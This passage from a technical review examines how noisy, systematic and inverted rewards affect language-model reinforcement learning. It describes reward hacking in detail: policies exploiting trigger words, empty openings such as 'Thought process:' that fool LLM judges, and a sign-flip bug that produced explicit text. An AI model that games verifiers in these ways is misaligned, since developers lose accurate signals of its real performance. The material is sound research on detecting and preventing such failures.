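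The basic version must be given the range of rewards and the number of intervals in the error process. A more general version trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and compares their prediction losses. The loss tends to rise with the number of intervals up to the number in the actual error process, then level off, and the method estimates that point by a vote among the critics. In 48 test settings with errors of the form that the critic assumes, Chen and colleagues' methods were best or within 5% of the best in 44, compared with 11 for the best existing method.

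The critic picks the most likely interval, so it relies on the true reward being observed more often than any other value. The faulty sensor reports 10 as 0 in 60% of cases, so the critic would settle on 0. A surrogate reward would handle this case correctly, but only with the right confusion matrix.

### Why group normalization cancels the correction

Cai and colleagues call the surrogate reward the *backward correction*, and El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula. Both point out that applying it in GRPO without other changes has no effect. The correction subtracts $a$ from every reward and divides the result by $J$. GRPO then subtracts the group average, which removes the shift, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scaling.

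In a group of eight answers with two rewarded, the surrogate rewards are 1.5 and −0.17, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.72. The advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as with the uncorrected rewards. Only a negative $J$ would change the advantages, because dividing by it reverses their signs.

El Mansouri and colleagues solve this in two ways. The first uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. The correction then multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, which restores the average update of a perfect verifier. They tested it on GSM8K with random flips at known rates:

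| False positive rate, false negative rate | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.0 | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
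| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped in every row. With mild noise, Llama-3.2-1B did better than with accurate rewards, which El Mansouri and colleagues attribute to a regularizing effect. But the correction only multiplies the advantages by a constant, so a developer could get the same updates without knowing the error rates by taking larger steps and weakening the KL penalty to match. A simpler explanation may be that the original settings were too cautious for Llama, and larger advantages helped for reasons unrelated to noise.

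The second solution keeps GRPO's division but replaces the observed standard deviation with an estimate of the true reward's standard deviation. The estimate comes from the variance of the surrogate rewards minus the part that the verifier's errors add. For the verifier with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.3$ and a policy that is right half the time, this difference is $0.67-0.42=0.25$, the variance of the true reward. In a small group, the difference can be negative (about −0.33 when seven of eight answers are rewarded), so El Mansouri and colleagues set a small positive minimum.

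They compared this version with ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, using two real reward models. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 79.1% with one and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the other. They also ran the surrogate reward with ordinary normalization, which scored 72.8% and 73.1%. They take the 72.8% as evidence that correcting only the average does harm. By their own algebra, though, that correction should produce the same advantages as none, so the 3.7-point drop probably reflects chance or implementation details, and it is larger than the gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points.

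### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Cai and colleagues also developed a *forward correction*, which needs only the false negative rate. It replaces the advantage with a fixed weight of $b$ for a rewarded answer and $b-1$ for an unrewarded one. With $b=0.3$, these weights are +0.3 and −0.7. A correct answer receives $0.7\times0.3-0.3\times0.7=0$ on average, and a wrong one receives $0.1\times0.3-0.9\times0.7=-0.6$, which is $-J$. On average, training therefore acts directly only on wrong answers, making them less likely. Correct answers gain the probability that wrong ones lose, since probabilities sum to one.

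Both weights equal the observed reward minus $1-b$, so the forward correction is a reward with a constant baseline. Any other constant would give the same average update, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. $b$ therefore affects training only by changing how much individual updates vary and how clipping affects them. This may explain why the forward correction's results hardly changed when they gave it a false negative rate between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of the actual 0.2. The backward correction did worse when they overestimated the error rates, because this makes the denominator too small and the updates too large.

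Cai and colleagues pass their corrected values to the training algorithm without dividing by the group's standard deviation, because this normalization would cancel the correction. Their comparisons with ordinary GRPO therefore change both the correction and the normalization.

With a real rule-based checker, the forward correction brought modest gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 41.1% on six mathematics tests when trained with the checker alone and 43.1% with TinyV's rechecks and the forward correction. It averaged 39.3% with the rechecks but no correction, and 29.6% with a language model as the only judge. Across four models, the full method beat the checker alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points, but for two of them the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right fell slightly.

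### Damage to other abilities

Cai and colleagues tested whether noisy rewards in mathematics training affect other abilities. The fall in Llama-3.2-3B's ARC-C score, mentioned in the first section, comes from this test, which also used MMLU (general knowledge), HellaSwag (everyday situations) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| Training | MMLU | ARC-C | HellaSwag | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
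| None | 60.7% | 73.9% | 55.0% | 28.4% |
| Accurate rewards | 61.1% | 73.9% | 55.9% | 29.1% |
| Noisy rewards | 50.0% | 43.9% | 33.9% | 19.4% |
| Backward correction | 60.8% | 73.8% | 55.6% | 28.8% |
| Forward correction | 61.3% | 74.2% | 56.1% | 29.2% |

Uncorrected noise lowered all four scores, and either correction prevented the losses. The GPQA score of 19.4% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model may have partly stopped answering in a format that could be scored.

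At the error rates Cai and colleagues normally used, 0.1 and 0.2, random errors should only slow training. One possible cause of the damage is the strong updates GRPO makes after single flips, together with a weak KL penalty ($\beta=0.001$). The corrected versions did not divide by the standard deviation, which may have protected the model as much as the corrections did. The damage also depends on the training setup. When El Mansouri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with Dr. GRPO, error rates of 0.3 and 0.4 lowered its MATH score by only 0.2 points.

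### Where correction fails

When $J$ is close to zero, the verifier's verdicts contain little information, and rescaling cannot add any. At $J=0.1$, the correction multiplies the variance by 100. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments at this value of $J$, the correction recovered 8.0 of the 26.0 points that Qwen3-0.6B had lost to noise, but only 3.6 of the 30.7 points that Llama-3.2-1B had lost.

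The error rates also become harder to estimate as $J$ shrinks. To estimate $J$ to within 10% with 95% confidence, the bound from El Mansouri and colleagues requires about 2,400 correct and 2,400 wrong labelled answers when $J=0.6$, but about 88,000 of each when $J=0.1$. If the true $J$ is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.1 too low, the estimate is negative and the correction trains the policy towards wrong answers.

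Error rates that vary between questions are a problem even when their averages are known exactly. Suppose that $J$ is 0.9 on half of the questions and −0.3 on the other half, and that the policy is equally accurate on both. The overall $J$ is 0.3, and dividing the two values by it gives 3 and −1. On the second half, the corrected reward favours wrong answers as strongly as a perfect verifier would favour correct ones. The formulas allow a separate pair of error rates for each question, but estimating them would require labelled answers to every question. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair for all questions and left finer estimates to future work.

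Cai and colleagues tested reward errors that depended on an answer's format. The false positive rate was 0.2 throughout, while the false negative rate was 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on the six mathematics tests before training, 17.6% after training with the uncorrected rewards, and 31.2% and 31.9% after training with the two corrections. This was a mild case because $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format, so correct answers were always more likely to be rewarded than wrong ones.

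Cai and colleagues show that their correction cannot remove all the bias when errors depend on content. The remaining bias equals the covariance between the errors and the direction of the update, among equally correct answers. For instance, if a judge tends to accept wrong answers that begin with a confident phrase, training still makes that phrase more common. They recommend improving the verifier in such cases.

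A wrong reference answer is even harder to correct, particularly if it matches a mistake the model often makes. The checker then rejects every correct answer to that question and accepts the mistake every time. Repeated observations would not expose the error, because they would all agree. Wang and colleagues acknowledge an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues that covers such cases. According to the theorem, every learner can be misled without some assumption about how rewards go wrong.

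## Systematic errors in the reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved that theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), using a model in which the reward is right in some situations and wrong in others. The model is older than RLVR and involves no language, but it shows why systematic errors can be far more harmful than random ones.

### Corrupt rewards in theory

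Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A *corrupt reward Markov decision process* adds a corruption function $C$, which turns the true reward of a state into the reward that the learner observes:

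$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

Here $\dot R(s)$ is the true reward of state $s$ and $\hat R(s)$ is the observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The corruption $C$ can differ from state to state. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so $C$ turns every true reward into 1 there and changes nothing elsewhere. A real example is a learner in a boat-racing game that circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

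Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, the true reward a learner misses compared with one that knows the true rewards from the start. Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible. This is because for any world, there is a possible second world with the same observed rewards, but where every true reward $r$ is replaced by $1-r$. The learner can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. The robot can't avoid this by baking cakes instead of standing in the shower, because the reward for cakes might be the false one.

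Designers usually know more than this, so Everitt and colleagues added favourable assumptions: only a few states are corrupt, many states have a high true reward, and the learner can reach any state and stay there. Even then, they constructed cases with as few as two possibly corrupt states in which the learner's average regret per step approaches $1-1/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. With 100 states, that is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. The result also holds for a learner that knows about the corruption and tries to maximize the true reward, because its observations don't reveal which states are corrupt.

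Random noise averages out over repeated visits to a state, so better states still have higher observed rewards on average when $J$ is positive. A corrupt state returns the same false reward on every visit, so averaging doesn't remove the error. The learner also seeks the highest observed reward, which leads it to the states whose rewards are most overstated. Even if only one state in thousands is corrupt in this way, the learner can end up spending nearly all its time there.

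In an experiment on a small grid, one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Some goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. Over a million steps, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.924 but a true reward of 0.0092, because it spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile.

One remedy is to optimize less. A *quantilising* agent explores all the states, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. On the same grid, it earned an average true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, but results varied widely between runs. The method depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones. Another remedy is to let the learner find out about a state without being in it, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the value of standing in the shower. If at most $q$ states give corrupt information, a majority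 vote among more than $2q$ independent views of a state gives its true reward.

### How a policy finds an error

The learners in this theory can visit every state, but a language model will never produce most of the possible responses to a prompt. A false positive can affect training only if the policy produces a response that triggers it.

Suppose a verifier accepts any response that contains a certain word, the *trigger*. The policy samples eight answers to a question, of which one is correct and another is wrong but contains the trigger. Only these two earn a reward of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of +1.73 and makes both more likely. On a harder question, where none of the eight answers is correct, only the one with the trigger earns a reward, and its advantage is +2.65. The trigger then appears more often in later samples, which gives training more opportunities to reinforce it.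 The same trigger also earns a reward on every question, while each question needs its own correct answer.

A simple comparison gives the condition for a trigger to spread. Let $c_1$ be the accuracy of responses with the trigger and $c_0$ the accuracy of responses without it. If the verifier accepts a wrong response containing the trigger with probability $q$, and makes no other errors, training favours the trigger as long as

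$$c_1+(1-c_1)\,q>c_0$$

The left side is the average reward with the trigger, and the right side is the average without it. If $q=1$, the trigger always earns the full reward, so it has an advantage until the other responses are all correct. If $q=0.5$ and responses with the trigger are never correct, the trigger loses its advantage once the other responses are right more than half the time.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the trigger or correct solutions spread first. A rare trigger appears in few groups and spreads slowly, so the policy may become accurate before the trigger is common enough to matter.

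### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested these dynamics on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the true reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, with four answers per question and new questions at every step. Accuracy started at roughly 20% and rose to about 90% during training with an exact verifier.

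The researchers then added one error at a time to the exact verifier. They call the outcome a *delay* if the policy learns more slowly but ends up about as accurate, a *plateau* if accuracy rises and then stops at a lower level, and a *collapse* if accuracy falls. The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
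| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the numerical tolerance, the verifier accepted nearly every answer after about 50 steps. Almost all rewards in a group were then equal, so the policy had little to learn from. Accuracy did not fall, because an approximately correct calculation does not conflict with a correct one. Part of the apparent progress in the plateau runs may also have come from more predictable output instead of better arithmetic, because sampling with less randomness raised the untrained Qwen model from 20.6% to 53.3%.

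The random errors also did some harm. When half of its correct answers went unrewarded, OLMo3-7B ended 13.5 points lower than when trained with the exact verifier. Egashira and colleagues still classify this as a delay, although the model had not caught up after 500 steps.

#### What decides the outcome

"Certainly" did less harm than "python" because the models still calculated after writing it, instead of making up a result. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that an exact verifier would give to responses containing the trigger. It is positive if those responses are more accurate than average and negative if less accurate.

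They then trained OLMo3-7B for up to 300 steps with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. The untrained model used each phrase in 5% to 15% of its responses. Four examples show the range of outcomes:

| Trigger | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
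| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. When the trigger was "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, the model repeated the prompt over and over instead of answering. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear as the model learned to calculate. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage, even rare ones, mostly led to plateaus because the triggers became more common along with correct answers.

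Gupta and Joshi summarize this as a rule that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but do not claim that their product determines the loss, and the four examples do not fit the rule. The product for "let me verify" lies between those for "reason step by" and "add the first", but the model trained with it was more accurate than the models trained with the other two. The sign of the conditional advantage seems to determine what kind of harm is possible, while the initial frequency affects whether a harmful trigger spreads in time.

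A less reliable trigger did less damage. When the verifier accepted "python" only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the error, and training was only slightly delayed. This fits the condition above, because answers with "python" were almost always wrong and so earned more reward than other answers only while those were right less than 80% or 50% of the time, respectively.

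Some errors were hard to exploit because the policy could not easily control what triggered them. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, it usually accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers throughout training, and learning was only delayed. The policy exploited the error more when the range was wide or close to the usual length of its answers.

The starting model can also change the outcome for the same verifier. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. But the numerical tolerance made it collapse at all but the smallest tolerance tested, whereas the other models had only plateaued. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not encourage it to improve.

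#### One-sided tolerance

Another test used two verifiers, one that accepted wrong answers only if they were too high and one that accepted them only if they were too low. Each accepted fewer wrong answers than a verifier with the same tolerance on both sides, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B.

A likely explanation is that a two-sided tolerance still encourages aiming for the correct answer. For the sum above, the correct answer is 79.637, and a 10% tolerance accepts values from about 71.7 to 87.6. A policy that calculates imprecisely is most likely to be rewarded if it aims for the middle of that range, which is the correct answer. If the verifier accepts only values from 79.637 to 87.6, a policy that aims for the correct answer gets no reward for half of its small errors, so it does better by aiming too high.

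#### Avoidable false negatives

A policy can learn to avoid a systematic false negative if it can produce correct answers that the verifier accepts. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues set the verifier to reject every answer in English. It rejected almost all correct answers at first, but its false negative rate fell quickly once the models found answers it would accept. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned to calculate, although later than usual.

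The policy learned an unwanted habit, but it still had to calculate correctly to earn a reward. If a verifier instead rejects every answer to a class of questions, the policy cannot work around the error and learns nothing from those questions.

The two kinds of error can interact. In a test that combined the English filter with the "Certainly" trigger and gave the filter priority, Qwen's switch to Chinese prevented it from using the trigger, and its learning was only delayed. OLMo collapsed in the same test.

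#### Occasional correct rewards

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with the exact one at regular intervals. For errors that caused a plateau, using the exact verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For "python", training still collapsed when the exact verifier was used infrequently, and preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

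In most cases, the policies learned to calculate correctly but kept the trigger in their responses. Once every response contained the trigger, the faulty verifier gave them all the same reward, so their advantages were zero and only the exact steps still affected training. Occasional correct rewards can therefore rescue accuracy without removing a habit learned from the faulty verifier.

### Exploitable errors in real rewards

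Egashira and colleagues built their errors deliberately, but similar errors also occur by accident. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one they discovered when a training run collapsed. They had used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large language model, to judge the policy's responses against reference answers. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted them although they contained no answer. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the outputs had become "Thought Process:".

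Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such empty responses on several judges. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" 60% to 90% of the time across five question sets. A policy can therefore earn more with this phrase than with real attempts if the judge accepts those attempts less often. The phrase is also short, easy to reproduce and usable for any question.

On one set, GPT-4o accepted the phrase in 28.9% of cases, OpenAI's o1 in 3.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet in 0.5%. Larger judges were not always safer. On the same set, Qwen2.5-7B accepted it in 11.7% of cases and the 72B version in 67.0%. Zhao and colleagues also trained new judges on 20,000 additional examples, each consisting of a solution's first sentence, labelled "incorrect". These judges rejected nearly all the empty responses and still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. Zhao and colleagues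 did not use them to train a policy, so the test does not show whether a policy would find other phrases that fool them.

Agents in games can exploit reward errors in a similar way. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used vision-language models, which process images and text, to measure how well an agent's behaviour matched a written instruction. The models gave high scores to behaviour that matched only part of the instruction. For "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", an agent could earn a reward just by picking up the tool. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents favoured easy actions that earned a reward, such as moving in a certain direction, over the difficult ones the task required.

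Huang and colleagues found that artificial reward models that made only false positives lowered agents' scores more than those that made only false negatives. Their theoretical explanation is that a false positive makes the agent appear closer to the goal than it is, which weakens a mathematical guarantee on its performance, whereas a false negative leaves the guarantee intact. A weaker guarantee does not prove that performance must be worse, but it is consistent with the experimental result.

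### Errors without a general shortcut

A verifier can also make the same mistake every time without giving the policy an easy way to get more reward. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied this in a preregistered experiment, fixing the main predictions and analyses before the data existed. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass those tests every time.

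Two groups of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B models trained on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps. One group received its rewards from the original tests and the other from about 100 additional tests per task. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, while accuracy on separate tasks was only 0.20 points lower (90% confidence interval for the loss: −0.42 to +0.74). Both groups improved on their starting model.

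The policy did not learn to exploit the weak tests. About 15% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training failed the additional tests, and the share was about the same in the last quarter. Further runs of 800 steps with two other model families also showed no increase in this share, though only one of these experiments was sensitive enough to make the result convincing. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes.

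A likely reason is that a program that wrongly passes the tests for one task usually fails the tests for another, so no equivalent of "python" works everywhere. Correct programs also earn the same reward as wrong ones that pass, so training doesn't favor the mistake when both appear in a group. In about 12% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, all the rewarded programs failed the additional tests. Training on those groups did reinforce mistakes, but not enough to make them more common overall.

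Zhang also examined all 2,821 such programs from the main experiment and judged only 47.57% to be wrong. Many of the others had failed because of problems in the additional tests. The original tests therefore did little damage partly because they made fewer errors than a simple comparison with the additional tests implied. The result applies to small models and short tasks, and a larger model might find shortcuts that these models could not.

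Wrong reference answers did more harm in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). Zhu and Kang started from mathematics problems for which an earlier project had replaced the correct answers with wrong ones generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After checking the problems, they removed 16.4% of them because the supposedly wrong answer was correct or the original reference was incomplete. They then trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

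The model trained only on wrong references scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct references. Averaged over five test sets, the gap grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong references to 9.8 points with 100%. The model trained only on wrong references still did better than the untrained model on a single attempt, but with several attempts per problem it was up to 6.1 points less likely to find a correct answer.

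Gupta and Joshi class these as errors that the policy cannot exploit, but Zhu and Kang argue that the model they studied exploited its existing misconceptions. They found that the average reward was 149% higher on the wrong references, which were mistakes the model already tended to make. The model still could not turn these mistakes into a single response that earned a reward on every question, because learning the wrong answer to one problem only helps on another if both involve the same mistake.

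This may also explain why training did not collapse. No correct answer earned a reward, so $J$ was zero or negative on every question, and the theory of random errors predicts at best no progress. But the rewarded answers, though different for each question, often shared a format and a general way of working. Training could reinforce those shared features and improve the score slightly. Consistent with this, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box.

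Random reference answers had a much worse effect. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the trained model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained one. One possible reason is that sensible reasoning rarely leads to such a number. With 16 answers per question, an answer that matches by luck is usually the only one rewarded, so it receives an advantage of about +3.87, however poor its reasoning.

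Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes that people had made in BIRD, a set of questions that a model answers by writing database queries. They checked 600 training examples and corrected 372. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. On mathematics problems with 50% wrong reference answers, the methods they tested for handling noisy rewards, including the forward correction, did about as well as ordinary GRPO, so these methods did not replace correcting the data.

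### Why an initial error rate predicts little

A verifier's error rate depends on the answers used to measure it. Before training, these come from the untrained model or a fixed collection, but training changes what the policy writes. In the experiment with "reason step by", the verifier initially accepted about 13% to 15% of wrong answers, because about that many contained the phrase. This gives a $J$ of about 0.85 to 0.87, well above the 0.5 of a verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers at random. Yet OLMo3-7B reached 87.4% with the random verifier and fell to 2% with the one that accepted the phrase.

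A fixed set of ordinary answers may not contain the trigger, so a judge could agree with human graders on every normal solution and still accept "Thought process:". Gupta and Joshi also cite a verifier whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models producing the answers became stronger. That verifier worked without reference answers and was measured outside reinforcement learning, so the size of the drop may not apply elsewhere.

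Accuracy measured before training is still a useful rough guide. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with at most 81% accuracy made one policy worse than it was at the start, while judges with at least 92% improved it. Small differences in accuracy are much less informative. In another case, even replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate one improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

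Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured the share that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This share predicted which tasks would later reward faulty programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean a perfect match in order). It could not predict how much the wrong rewards would harm the policy.

Developers can also search for triggers directly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated misleading answers and compared the results of a faulty verifier with those of a stricter one. One faulty mathematics checker took the first number in a response as the answer, so a wrong final answer passed if the correct number came first. An automatic search that kept and varied the highest-scoring answers reached an average reward of 0.967 with this checker, although only 15.4% of its answers were correct. Requiring a clearly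 marked final answer reduced the checker's false positive rate on the misleading answers from 83% to 23%, and further checks reduced it to zero. However, Ray used a small, fixed set of answer templates, and a language model can produce triggers outside that set. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and comparing the training reward with a more trustworthy score throughout.

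## Inverted rewards

Training on a negated reward pushes a policy towards the lowest true reward it can find. Most tasks have many more ways to fail than to succeed, so the policy usually settles on an easy way to fail instead of learning one that takes skill.

### What a negated reward asks for

Suppose the answer to a mathematics problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. Under a negated yes-or-no reward, the correct answer earns −1 and any other response, even a blank one, earns 0. A policy that tries to solve such problems and is right 20% of the time averages −0.2, while one that always leaves the answer blank averages 0, the highest possible score. A policy could also score 0 by solving each problem and then giving a plausible wrong answer, but this is much harder and earns no extra reward.

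When the reward is inverted, an answer such as "banana" is reinforced on every problem because it is always wrong. Once all the answers in a group are wrong, they receive the same reward, and GRPO makes no further change to the policy. The policy therefore tends to keep the first answer it finds that is reliably wrong.

A KL penalty affects which wrong answers the policy learns to give. All wrong answers earn the same reward, but the penalty is smaller for those the starting model already tends to give. The policy therefore makes the starting model's usual mistakes more often.

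A negated reward can teach something more specific if some failures score lower than others, or if failing takes skill, as when a player tries to lose to an opponent who moves at random. The outcome also depends on where the training data come from. Learners that train on a fixed record of past behaviour can escape harm, for reasons the next section explains. A later section covers inverted rewards on arithmetic problems that a language model could not have memorized.

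### OpenAI's GPT-2 bug

A programming error at OpenAI produced an inverted reward with a very specific worst outcome. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Human labelers chose the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. PPO then trained the policy on the combined reward

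$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and the second term is the KL penalty for a single response. With the correct signs, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each text by a factor that grows with the text's score:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

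Flipping only the sign of $r$ changes the factor to $e^{-r/\beta}$. The best policy then favors low-scoring text, but text that the starting model would almost never write remains unlikely.

Flipping only the penalty's sign rewards the policy for moving away from the starting model. The best policy then puts all its probability on the text with the highest value of $r-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This value is higher for texts that are less likely under the starting model, so the policy produces gibberish unless gibberish has an extremely low reward. Flipping the reward's sign as well changes the value to $-r-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which also favours gibberish.

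For example, suppose the starting model chooses among three continuations, and $\beta=1$. A pleasant one has a probability of 90% and a score of 2, an offensive one has a probability of just under 10% and a score of −3, and a string of gibberish has a probability of one in a million and a score of −2.

| Signs | What training maximizes | Best policy in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | score minus penalty | pleasant text, 99.9% of the time |
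| Score flipped | negated score minus penalty | offensive text, 94% of the time |
| Penalty flipped | score plus penalty | gibberish, always |
| Both flipped | negated score plus penalty | gibberish, always |

Ziegler and colleagues report that a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. They explain that a flipped reward normally leads to gibberish. In this case, however, the bug reversed the KL penalty as well, and the model wrote fluent text with negative sentiment. The labelers' instructions said to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a summary for a wider audience, repeats this explanation almost word for word.

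Neither account explains how the text could have stayed fluent with both signs flipped. "The reward" may mean the combined reward $R$, which already includes the penalty. Negating $R$ flips both terms and should produce gibberish, as the authors say. If the bug then flipped the penalty a second time, the penalty would have its correct sign again and only the score would be inverted. This explanation fits everything they report, but it is a guess, because they published neither the faulty code nor measurements from the run.

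Other details in the paper suggest that the penalty was working. A model trained with the correct reward but no penalty produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", so fluency depended on the penalty even when the reward was right. In the main sentiment experiments, the software also raised $\beta$ whenever the policy moved too far from the starting model. With a reversed penalty, this would have driven the policy even further away.

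The labelers had correctly marked explicit text as the worst kind, but the inverted score rewarded the model for producing it. A more accurate reward model could have made the outcome worse by identifying the lowest-rated text more reliably. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest giving every labeler a way to stop training, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to halt a production line.

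### Reversed rewards in a game and in grading

The GPT-2 bug was an accident and had no comparison run. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in which a small neural network learned Connect Four. The network was always rewarded for the result of each game. In some runs it also received a *dense reward*, which scores individual moves by simple tactical rules, such as rewarding a block and penalizing a missed win. The test compared no dense reward, the original dense reward, and the same dense reward multiplied by −1.

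They repeated the comparison with three random seeds, using the same initial network for all three conditions within each seed. Each learner played 20,000 training games and then 60 test games against three opponents, one of which moved at random. The last two columns come from the training records and show the average number of moves the learners made per training game and the average number of times the dense reward was nonzero.

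| Reward | Test games won | Learner's moves per training game | Nonzero dense rewards per training game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game result only | 103 of 180 (57.2%) | 6.8 | 0 |
| Result and original dense reward | 84 of 180 (46.7%) | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Result and reversed dense reward | 5 of 180 (2.8%) | 11.3 | 5.0 |

The reversed reward did severe damage with every seed, leaving the learner with one, one and three wins out of 60. The reward for winning still had its correct sign, but the learner could get more reward from bad moves. The rules score a missed win at −0.8, so the reversed version gives 0.8 for it, and winning gives 1. Two missed wins therefore give more reward than a victory, and a victory also ends the game, which stops the learner from collecting any more reward.

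This probably explains why the games became so much longer. Like the robot that gains points for staying in a maze, the learner seems to have discovered how to prolong a game while collecting rewards for mistakes, which takes more skill than losing quickly.

The original dense reward did not help, even though reversing it severely hurt performance. With one seed, learners given the original dense reward won 8 fewer games than learners given only the game result. With another seed they won 11 fewer, and with the third they won the same number. One reason may be that the rules mistakenly rewarded a move for blocking a threat even if the opponent could win elsewhere on the next turn. In a separate check of stored positions, Luan and colleagues found 149 moves that the rules classed as necessary blocks although the opponent could win immediately whatever the learner did.

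Three seeds are too few for a firm estimate of the difference between training with and without the original dense reward. Even if the difference has the same sign in all three seeds, an exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.25. Reversing the dense reward's sign hurts performance by much more than the variation between seeds. This shows that the learner responds to the dense reward, but not that the reward is useful with its original sign.

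When the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for grading open-ended answers, negating the criteria also does far more harm than omitting some of them. Gupta and Joshi cite results in which negated rubrics reduced scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics lowered them only gradually. They compare negated rubrics to a verifier with $J$ below zero and incomplete rubrics to one with a smaller but positive $J$.

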